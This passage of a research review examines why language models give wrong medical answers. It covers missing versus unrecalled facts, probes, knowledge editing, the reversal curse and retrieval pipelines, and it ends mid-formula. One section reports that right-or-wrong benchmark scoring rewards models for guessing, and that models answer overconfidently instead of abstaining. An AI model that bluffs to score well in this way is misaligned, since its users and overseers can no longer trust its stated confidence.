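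The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on the original question and saved its internal vectors, then ran it on a question that named a different drug group, chosen so that the other option became correct. They repeated the second run with some of the saved vectors pasted in to see which ones brought back the original answer. Vectors from the first ten layers at the drug group's name had a large effect. The effect was strongest at tokens in the middle of the name, whereas earlier work on general facts had found it strongest at the subject's last token.

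The choice of questions may explain part of this difference. "Vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" end in the same word, so pasting in an early-layer vector for "agents" changes little. The tokens that distinguish the two groups come earlier in the question, and pasting in their vectors in the first few layers is nearly the same as changing the question's words. The experiment therefore shows where the model takes in the name of the drug group more clearly than where it stores which drugs belong to the group.

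Khwaja and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, to tell opposite drug groups apart. Probes did little better than chance when they used one token at a time, but were almost perfect when they used the sum over all tokens in the name. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug group is distributed across its tokens. But the probe using the sum was already most accurate before the first layer, where the vectors contain little more than the identity of the tokens. A probe could score that well just by detecting that "agonists" and "antagonists" are different words.

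Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped a wider range of medical knowledge in five open models. They combined four methods, which included patching and removing whole layers to see how much the answers deteriorated. The clearest map is for Llama-3.3-70B, whose layers they numbered from 0:

| Type of knowledge | Layers where the methods place it |
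|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Doses | 0–40, but inconclusive |

Most of this knowledge lies in the first half of the model, which fits the idea that the enriching happens in early layers. The model also grouped drugs more by medical specialty than by mechanism. If that grouping affects recall, the model might be more likely to confuse two heart drugs than two drugs with the same mechanism and different uses, but the researchers did not test this. The layer ranges are too wide to locate any single fact, and finding a type of knowledge in a layer does not show that the model can use it.

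If medical facts had clear locations in a model, researchers should be able to correct a wrong one by rewriting the weights there. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on exam questions that three small models had got wrong. Most methods corrected fewer than half of the targeted answers, although earlier studies had reported success rates above 90% on general facts. ROME, one of the best-known methods, corrected 33% of the targeted MedMCQA answers in Llama-3.1-8B. After those edits, only 62% of the model's previously correct answers to test questions on other topics stayed correct. Exam questions often depend on several facts, so rewriting one association may not be enough. Even so, the damage to other answers suggests that medical facts share weights.

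### Testing storage and recall separately

The most direct evidence for recall failures comes from tests that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models were four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3, five OpenAI models from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.2, and four sizes of Google's open Gemma 3.

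To test encoding, Calderon and colleagues gave the model the original Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the fact. The model made eight attempts at completing the sentence and eight at answering a question placed at the end of the passage. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task were correct. They reasoned that a model that can reproduce a fact in its original setting must have stored it, even if no other prompt brings it out.

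To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. One of their facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. A direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. They worded each question in two ways, and a model "knew" the fact only if it passed all four. They ran the recall questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before answering. The results sort facts into five profiles:

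| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, and with thinking they still failed on 11% to 12%. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Among smaller models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion had failed to encode 23%. This agrees with the evidence from medicine that missing facts explain more of the errors in small models than in large ones.

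The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between encoding and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four recall questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any single task or question, and each result was independent of the others. The rule would score it as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but recalling only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though it was equally good at both. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is smaller.

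Counting only direct questions avoids much of this problem. By that measure, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it still failed on about one in six. Some of these failures may involve facts that the passage helped it infer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove any that a reader could guess from the context. A real recall gap seems likely, but it is probably smaller than the headline figures.

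Their results on rare facts are harder to attribute to scoring. They compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the rates gives the share of all facts that it could recall directly:

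popular: 0.995 × 0.846 = 84%
rare: 0.945 × 0.633 = 60%

If Gemini 3 Pro had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the second figure would have risen only to 63%. Weaker encoding therefore explains about 3 points of the 24-point gap between the two figures. This undermines the usual inference that a rare fact is missing from the model, at least for the largest models.

When models built for thinking used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking helps models retrieve facts, though reasoning from related facts could also contribute.

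### When the question runs the other way

Models were usually worse at reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. This is a mild case of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails when asked about B. But when given four answer options, the models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions but can't produce the answer in one of them.

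Other researchers think the two directions are stored separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little evidence of a single stored fact that works in both directions, even in models trained in ways that reduce the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, training only on the forward direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. On this account, a failure on a reverse question is an encoding failure.

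The multiple-choice result also fits this account. A model that has stored only "Oasis → Boardwalk" can still choose the right band from four options, because it can check whether each band leads to "Boardwalk". It can't do this when it has to produce the name without a list of options. A correct multiple-choice answer therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the reverse link.

The distinction matters in medicine because clinical questions usually reverse the order in which reference texts present facts. A drug label starts with the drug and lists its contraindications, while a doctor treating someone with a blood clot may ask which painkillers to avoid. Textbooks tend to describe a disease and then its symptoms, but patients start with the symptoms. If the direction effect also holds for medical facts, a model could correctly list the contraindications of every common painkiller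 and still miss some of those drugs when asked which ones to avoid for a given condition.

### Whether the result carries over to medicine

The 95% to 98% figure applies to Wikipedia facts on various subjects, and Calderon and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other kinds of text. They also selected facts that do not change over time and have exactly one correct answer. Many medical facts meet neither condition, since guidelines change and questions such as "What rules out codeine?" have several right answers.

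Their rare facts were not especially rare by medical standards, either. Even the least-viewed ones had a Wikipedia page, while many relations in medical vocabularies have none. For many of the contraindications in *LABEL*, there may be no passage to cut off, so the encoding test could not be run on them.

The result is most likely to apply to well-documented medical facts and the largest models. If GPT-5 got a common drug's main side effect wrong, a recall failure would be a more plausible explanation than a missing fact. The near-chance scores in *LABEL* don't contradict this, because they came from much smaller models. Researchers could run the same test on drug labels or guidelines, since the method is automated and costs about $500 for a frontier model.

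### Answers that a hint brings out

Another way to look for stored facts is to give the model part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with up to 72 billion weights, on general-knowledge questions. When the answer had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

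A hint also gives away information. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues tested for this by starting the answer to each question once with the right first token and once with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. A model that was only guessing from the hint should have continued both with equal confidence. The four models they tested were more confident after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence of stored knowledge, but the models were still more confident after the wrong token at least a third of the time.

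The same test would not work on the codeine statement, because the first token of the answer is the whole answer. The test would work better on open questions about drugs, although the first letters of a drug's name can greatly narrow the choice.

Some apparent recall failures are only differences in format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) but incorrectly afterwards. Most of the incorrect answers had the wrong format or length, and relatively few named the wrong thing. A strict grader would count all of these failures as lost facts.

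The closest medical evidence concerns images. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about scans and tissue slides, then trained linear probes to predict the right option from the models' internal vectors. Gemma-4B chose correctly 57% of the time when asked, while its probe was right 79% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models contain more of the answer than they express. But each probe learned from up to 1,000 questions with their correct answers, while the models received no such examples in the main comparison. The probe could have learned which answers tend to be right for which kinds of question, so the 22-point gap may partly reflect that training rather than hidden knowledge. Reading a scan is also a different task from recalling a fact about a drug.

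### Detecting a wrong answer without correcting it

Probes can also predict whether a model's answer will be wrong, without predicting the right answer. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used four sets of questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA, and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. Their probe read the neuron activations in one feed-forward block just before the model began its answer.

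They scored each probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong than to a randomly chosen one it got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The four probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86.

These scores partly reflect the mix of datasets. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but under 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions, so a probe could do well on the mixture just by detecting which dataset a question came from. The table compares the reported scores with those from ranking each question only by its dataset's error rate, calculated from the study's counts. It also shows the probe's scores when trained and tested within one exam.

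| Model | Probe, all datasets | Dataset error rate alone | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe barely beats the shortcut, and within a single exam it is only modestly better than guessing. For Llama, it clearly detects something more. That could be a state of the model, such as a failed retrieval, or a property of the question, such as its difficulty, which could be detected in any model's vectors. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates these possibilities by training probes on one model's vectors to predict another model's errors. If those probes work as well as probes trained on the model's own vectors, the signal comes from the question.

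Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct the answers. They adjusted the neurons most strongly associated with wrong answers and, in other runs, shifted the block's output along the direction that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Adjusting the selected neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger adjustments did not make answers more accurate. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a reliable benefit, though several included fewer than 50 wrong answers, too few to detect a modest benefit.

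One reason may be that the signal is spread across many neurons. A probe using 500 neurons picked at random did almost as well as one using the best neurons, so changing a small set leaves many others carrying the same information. The researchers adjusted only one layer at a time, and adjusting several together might work better.

A probe can still be useful without a way to correct the answer. A chatbot could use it to decide when to search for a source or decline to answer, but it would raise many false alarms. When the probe was set to catch 80% of Llama's wrong answers, 53% of the answers it flagged were right.

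The probe could succeed even if the right answers were never stored, because a model that had learned nothing about an obscure drug might also be in a detectably different state when asked about it. The failed corrections count against the simplest version of the recall view, in which a few identifiable neurons block an answer that the model would otherwise give, but they don't show that the facts were missing.

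## The view that the model guesses or reasons badly

A missing or unreachable fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of "I don't know". Some researchers therefore look for the cause of errors in how models use the knowledge they have. One version of this view is that training teaches models to guess. Another is that models have the relevant facts but draw the wrong conclusion from them. Either could explain the codeine mistake. GPT-4o-mini might have answered "True" on weak evidence, or it might have had the facts about what codeine does but failed to infer that a clot in the leg doesn't matter.

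### Why pretraining leaves errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument about guessing. It argues that pretraining makes some hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, unavoidable for a model that always answers, and that later training and testing discourage the model from declining to answer. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and Nature published a revised version in May 2026.

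Their main example is birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't work it out.

The singleton bound estimates how often this will happen. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 100 times: Einstein's 60 times, ten other people's twice each, and twenty people's once each. Those twenty are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. The share of a sample made up of things that occur only once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates its training text will still give dates for them, and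 nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce the answers that the model rates as likely. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%. They also show that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum.

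The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with each answer drawn at random, independently of the others. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, states each fact in only one way and resembles the questions people later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the last three assumptions fail. But if the facts follow a pattern, a model can infer some it has never seen, and its error rate can fall below the bound.

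Medicine has both kinds of fact. The name "Noonan syndrome" gives no clue that the condition involves the SOS1 gene, and nobody could deduce that a guideline sets a heart-rate threshold at 170 beats per minute rather than 175. But anyone who knows that opioids slow breathing can predict that codeine is dangerous for people who already breathe too slowly. The bound is therefore more relevant to gene names and numerical thresholds than to many contraindications.

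The bound is also uninformative for questions with only a few possible answers. A true/false question has one wrong answer, so 2/E equals 2 and the right-hand side is negative. With five options, 2/E is 0.5, which cancels out any singleton rate below 50%. The bound therefore can't explain the codeine verdict. Kalai and colleagues' separate results for multiple-choice questions depend on how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, not on how many facts appeared only once in its training data.

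The bound applies only to pretrained models because of its calibration term, δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a miscalibrated model could lower its prediction error by rescaling its probabilities. Later training does not push δ towards zero, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate its training text poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

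The singleton bound is thus partly a version of the missing-fact view, but it also distinguishes lacking a fact from making a claim anyway. In *LABEL*, for example, Granite-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B both seemed to lack many facts about contraindications, but only Granite usually declined to answer.

### How grading rewards a guess

The second part of the argument is that evaluation after pretraining rewards guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair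 answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model has probability p of being right and an error costs c points, its average gain from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × c

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if this is positive. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.) Suppose a model is 60% confident that a clot rules out codeine:

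| Points lost for an error | Confidence above which answering pays | Average gain from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Medical exams used as benchmarks usually fall in the first row. Even a test designed to measure medical hallucinations can favour guessing. Med-HALT, which Kim and colleagues used in an earlier version of their paper, gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.25 for an incorrect one. Random guessing among four options therefore earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06 points per question on average. Under the formula as written, answering "I don't know" also loses 0.25 points unless it matches the answer key.

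The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not how many errors it causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring systems, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains no such experiment.

Later studies tested whether stating the scoring rule in the prompt changes models' behaviour. The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), included a trial with four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that these models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. They still answered too often or chose the wrong questions to answer.

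Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion weights) on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this rate to 91%. Yet with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, the threshold barely affected their choices.

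These small models mostly reacted to being offered a particular reply, and did not weigh the odds as a student in an exam would. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, who make a claim about the habits that training instils, not about whether a model calculates its expected score. But it suggests that stating a penalty is a weak remedy for models not trained to follow one.

Moon's results on overconfidence are closer to the original claim. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider after training on graders' preferences. This suggests that later training can make models overconfident. The result doesn't show that right-or-wrong scoring is the reason, because graders may also favour a confident tone.

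Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A model trained this way should ideally answer only when it is more than 50% confident. But a fixed penalty sets only one threshold, and a medical chatbot might need a higher one for doses than for general advice. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds stated in the prompt, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds that were absent from its training.

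Guessing doesn't explain every confident error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that learned a false belief from its training text, or a recommendation that has since changed, may be highly confident in it. It would then answer even if wrong answers were heavily penalized.

### Physicians who blamed reasoning

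Kim and colleagues mainly blame poor reasoning. In the November 2025 version of their paper, they report that physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might treat a drug's side effect as a symptom of the original disease (a causal failure) or place a treatment before the symptom that prompted it (a temporal failure).

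The researchers' other main evidence is that step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. General models also did better than medical ones, which they take as a sign that broad reasoning ability matters more than extra medical text.

The earlier version of the paper describes one such audit, in which the researchers gave 20 Massachusetts General Hospital case records from the New England Journal of Medicine to each of five models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise then marked the hallucinations in the answers and assigned each a type and a risk level.

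GPT-4o had hallucination rates of 24.6% for ordering events, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22.0% for diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had rates of 0.5% or less on every task, and neither hallucinated in diagnosis, which might seem the hardest of the three.

The choice of tasks makes reasoning failures likely to outnumber other errors. All three tasks gave the model the patient's record, which included the dates and test results. Putting events in order takes little medical knowledge, and most mistakes in it are bound to be temporal. If the audit behind the 64% to 72% figure used similar tasks, the figure partly reflects the tasks the researchers chose.

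The annotators also often disagreed. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of labels both annotators had used by the number either had used, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The average was 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the level of risk. In one example, three annotators read the same GPT-4o timeline and each found a different fault. One noticed that it left out the patient's gastric bypass, a crucial clue to the diagnosis, another that it didn't account for two visits to the doctor, and the third that it put findings at the wrong times. The annotators in that audit labelled what was wrong, such as an unsupported medication or time, but not why. Physicians may agree even less about whether an error came from bad reasoning, because that takes a further judgement.

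Step-by-step reasoning may also improve answers by helping a model retrieve stored facts as well as combine them, as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from Wikipedia. An improvement is evidence that the model wasn't missing the fact, since its weights haven't changed, but it doesn't show whether the original error was in recall or reasoning.

### Physicians who blamed missing knowledge

Two other doctors reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025). The model they reviewed was Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, after it had been trained on worked solutions to medical exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish. They looked at 20 questions it had got wrong and attributed the errors to overlooked or misused information in the question, missing medical facts, and bad reasoning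 from the facts the model had.

Eleven doctors then reviewed 75 more answers in their native languages. Ferrazzi and colleagues concluded that limited medical knowledge was the main bottleneck. They saw most of the apparent reasoning failures as trouble integrating clinical information, not as faulty logic. Their main text doesn't say how many errors of each type the doctors found. Only one doctor judged each answer, so agreement between doctors can't be measured.

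One of their examples is a clear factual error. A man has a scaly rash on his trunk, palms and soles, inflamed joints, red eyes and sores on his penis, 20 days after risky sex. The correct diagnosis was Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis triggered by an infection. The model wrote that this syndrome does not typically cause such skin lesions, and chose secondary syphilis. The reviewing doctor noted that the lesions are classic features of Reiter's syndrome. This error doesn't prove the fact was missing from the weights, because the model might have named the lesions if asked to list the syndrome's features.

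A second example fits two categories. A man who fell two metres and landed on his feet has tingling in one thigh and abnormal sensations in both feet, which suggest a spinal injury. The model chose to sit him up to examine his neck. The correct answer was to feel his abdomen and then roll him over, keeping his spine straight, to check his middle and lower back. The doctor recorded a knowledge error, because the model focused on the neck, and a logical error, because it did not account for the risk that sitting him up could make a spinal injury worse. Someone else could attribute the second error to a missing fact: that you shouldn't sit up a patient with a possible spinal injury.

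In a third case, a five-year-old's blood tests showed a long-standing hepatitis B infection. The inactive carrier phase appeared in the model's reasoning, but its final answer was "chronic infection" instead of "asymptomatic carrier". An asymptomatic carrier of this kind has a chronic infection, so the answer was less specific than the answer key but not false. Neither missing knowledge nor bad reasoning describes this case well.

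Ferrazzi and colleagues also tried to measure the two causes through training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on different versions of the same material and averaged its accuracy over three exams in three languages:

| Training material | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 51.6% |
| With worked solutions | 54.3% |
| With worked solutions based on Wikipedia passages | 56.7% |
| The same, with all three languages together | 57.6% |

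Adding reasoning raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and basing that reasoning on Wikipedia added another 2.4. The first gain isn't purely from reasoning, because the larger Qwen3-32B model wrote the solutions after seeing the correct answers. A solution that explains why an answer is right contains medical facts even without Wikipedia.

Another experiment has a similar problem. Nine models gained an average of 4.7 points on MedQA when their prompts included two worked solutions to randomly chosen questions, compared with about 8 points when the solutions were to similar questions. The researchers attribute the gain from random examples to reasoning, since these would rarely contain the relevant facts. But with the comparison prompt, the models had to answer without any explanation. Some of the gain could have come just from letting them write before answering, which can also help recall.

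### Why the two audits disagree

The models differed greatly in size. Small models lack more facts, so an audit of Qwen3-8B should find more knowledge errors than an audit of a frontier model. The share of errors due to reasoning can also rise when reasoning improves. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors from missing facts and 10 from bad reasoning on 100 questions, while a large one makes 2 and 5. Reasoning accounts for 25% of the small model's errors and 71% of the large one's, even though the large model makes half as many reasoning errors. A figure of 64% to 72% may therefore mean that the model makes few other errors, not that it reasons poorly.

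The questions also differed. The hospital cases in Kim and colleagues' earlier audit included pages of detail, and much of the work was organising it. Exam questions give a short description, and the candidate must supply the medical facts. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses would therefore make more knowledge errors on the exams and more ordering errors on the hospital cases.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how the studies label errors. Ferrazzi and colleagues' "limited knowledge" category includes a failure to take in the full patient history, difficulty applying standard diagnostic protocols and a lack of nuanced clinical judgement. Many physicians would call all three reasoning failures. In Yan and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 counted knowledge gaps separately from failures to account for the patient's circumstances, and found far more of these failures.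 Merging the two categories, as Ferrazzi and colleagues come close to doing, would make "knowledge" look like a leading cause in Yan and colleagues' study too.

Both audits also infer the cause of an error from the finished answer, which may not reveal it. Ferrazzi and colleagues themselves warn that a model's written reasoning isn't a faithful account of how it reached its decision. A false statement in the explanation could have caused the wrong choice, or the model could have generated it to fit a choice it was already likely to make.

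### Tests that separate the causes

Changing the conditions and asking again gives better evidence than labelling a finished answer. The codeine statement shows how this could work.

One test of this view is to supply the relevant fact in the prompt. If the prompt states that a deep vein thrombosis does not rule out codeine, and GPT-4o-mini still answers "True" when asked whether it does, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Either the model failed to use the text, or its existing association outweighed the text. A corrected answer is much less informative, because the prompt contains the answer and the model would get it right whether it had originally lacked the fact, failed to recall it or guessed.

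Supplying an ordinary list of codeine's contraindications is a harder test, because the correct answer depends on clots being absent from the list. In Li and colleagues' test, more than half of GPT-4o-mini's errors on false statements remained after retrieval. The model may have failed to draw a conclusion from what the text left out, or the search may not have found enough relevant facts to support a conclusion.

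A second test is to rephrase or reverse the question. Asking GPT-4o-mini to list codeine's contraindications would show whether it could produce them without help. Combining this with the supplied list separates some of the explanations:

| Lists the contraindications correctly when asked | Answers correctly when given the list | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The original wording did not bring out the list (recall failure) |
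| Yes | No | The model knows the list but does not infer that a clot is no obstacle (reasoning failure) |
| No | Yes | The list is missing, or neither question brings it out |
| No | No | Missing knowledge is not the only problem |

The reversed question, which painkillers someone with a clot should avoid, is less informative. If the model names codeine, it makes the false association in both directions. If it doesn't, it may simply have named more obvious drugs, such as anti-inflammatories, which can cause bleeding in people taking blood thinners.

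Asking for the verdict in several wordings could help distinguish a guess from a false belief. A model choosing at random would give the same verdict on five independent wordings only one time in sixteen. If GPT-4o-mini answered every time that the clot ruled out codeine, it would probably have learned a false association. If its verdict varied, it might be guessing, or it might have learned the fact but retrieve it only with some wordings. If it also ruled out paracetamol when that replaced codeine in the question, it would be responding to the words "contraindicated" and "deep vein thrombosis" whatever the drug.

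A third test is to let the model reason in writing before it answers. GPT-4o-mini might write that codeine is an opioid, that opioids slow breathing and the bowel, and that neither effect makes a clot more dangerous, then answer "False". This would show that its weights contained enough to reach the right verdict, but not whether it had retrieved a stored list or worked out the answer from the drug's effects. If the verdict were still wrong, a false claim in the written steps, such as that codeine promotes clotting, would suggest a problem with knowledge, while true statements followed by the wrong conclusion would suggest a problem with reasoning. Because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, it would be worth correcting the suspect step and checking whether the verdict changes.

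The last test is to let the model answer "I don't know". Li and colleagues asked for a verdict of true or false, so an unsure model had to guess. If GPT-4o-mini chose "I don't know", the original error was probably a forced guess, though the fact could still be missing from the model or hard to retrieve. If it still answered "True", it could be overconfident, have learned something false, or tend to answer every question. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that many studies of abstention use questions that have no proper answer. Those results may not carry over to the codeine statement, which has an answer that the model may lack.

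In Moon's results, one added line raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, so a model may decline because of the instruction rather than uncertainty. The abstention test therefore needs a comparison. Researchers could put the same instruction before statements that GPT-4o-mini reliably gets right, such as that codeine causes constipation. If it declined those too, its "I don't know" about the clot would be weak evidence about whether it had learned that fact.

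## The case that supplied text reduces errors

A relevant passage in the prompt can correct an error whether the model never learned the fact, failed to recall it or guessed. Developers who use retrieval-augmented generation can therefore improve a model's answer about codeine without first finding out why it was wrong.

If GPT-4o-mini never learned codeine's contraindications, a passage that lists them supplies the missing information. The model attends to the passage in the same way as it attends to the question, so it needs to be able to read a list but doesn't need to know anything about codeine.

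If the model had stored the list but the question didn't bring it out, the passage works as a cue. Calderon and colleagues relied on this effect to test whether a model had encoded a fact, by showing the model the text that normally comes before that fact. So a passage might help even if it doesn't contain the answer. For example, describing codeine as an opioid that slows breathing could be enough to bring out the rest.

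When a model would otherwise guess, a supplied passage gives it an answer to copy, which makes that answer much more probable than the others. Developers can also tell the model to answer only from the passages, decline if they don't cover the question, and cite the ones it used so that readers can check them.

Supplied text helps less with reasoning errors, unless it makes the reasoning unnecessary. For example, a guideline can name the right painkiller for someone with kidney failure, whereas a list of codeine's contraindications still leaves the model to apply them to the patient.

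### From a question to a cited answer

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline in enough detail to follow. The pipeline was built to answer questions about oral cancer from a 156-page German guideline, but the codeine question could go through the same steps.

Someone first has to choose the documents. For codeine, official drug labels would be a sensible choice because they have a section on contraindications. Research papers would be a worse choice, since few list the conditions that rule out an old painkiller.

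Software then splits the documents into passages, because a whole guideline would bury the relevant lines in other text. Vollmer and colleagues used passages of about 400 tokens, with 64 tokens of overlap so that a recommendation at a boundary would keep its context. Very short passages are harder to find. In Zhang, Phan and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (2026), a search for relevant text scored 83% on average with paragraphs and 72.5% with single sentences. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "It is contraindicated in acute asthma" doesn't name the drug, codeine.

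When a question arrives, the software searches the passages in two ways. Keyword search usually relies on BM25, a formula that scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Each shared word adds:

rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, A is the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, one mention scores the word's full rarity weight and ten mentions score slightly less than twice that, so further repetition soon adds little. The rarity weight is close to ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 30,000 of 100,000 passages contained "drug" and 100 contained "codeine", the weights would be about 1.2 and 6.9. BM25 would therefore rank passages containing "codeine"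 higher, but it would miss a passage that used only a brand name for it.

Vector search can find passages that use different words. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns the question and every passage into vectors, and has learned to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the question's vector q with a passage's vector p by the cosine of the angle between them:

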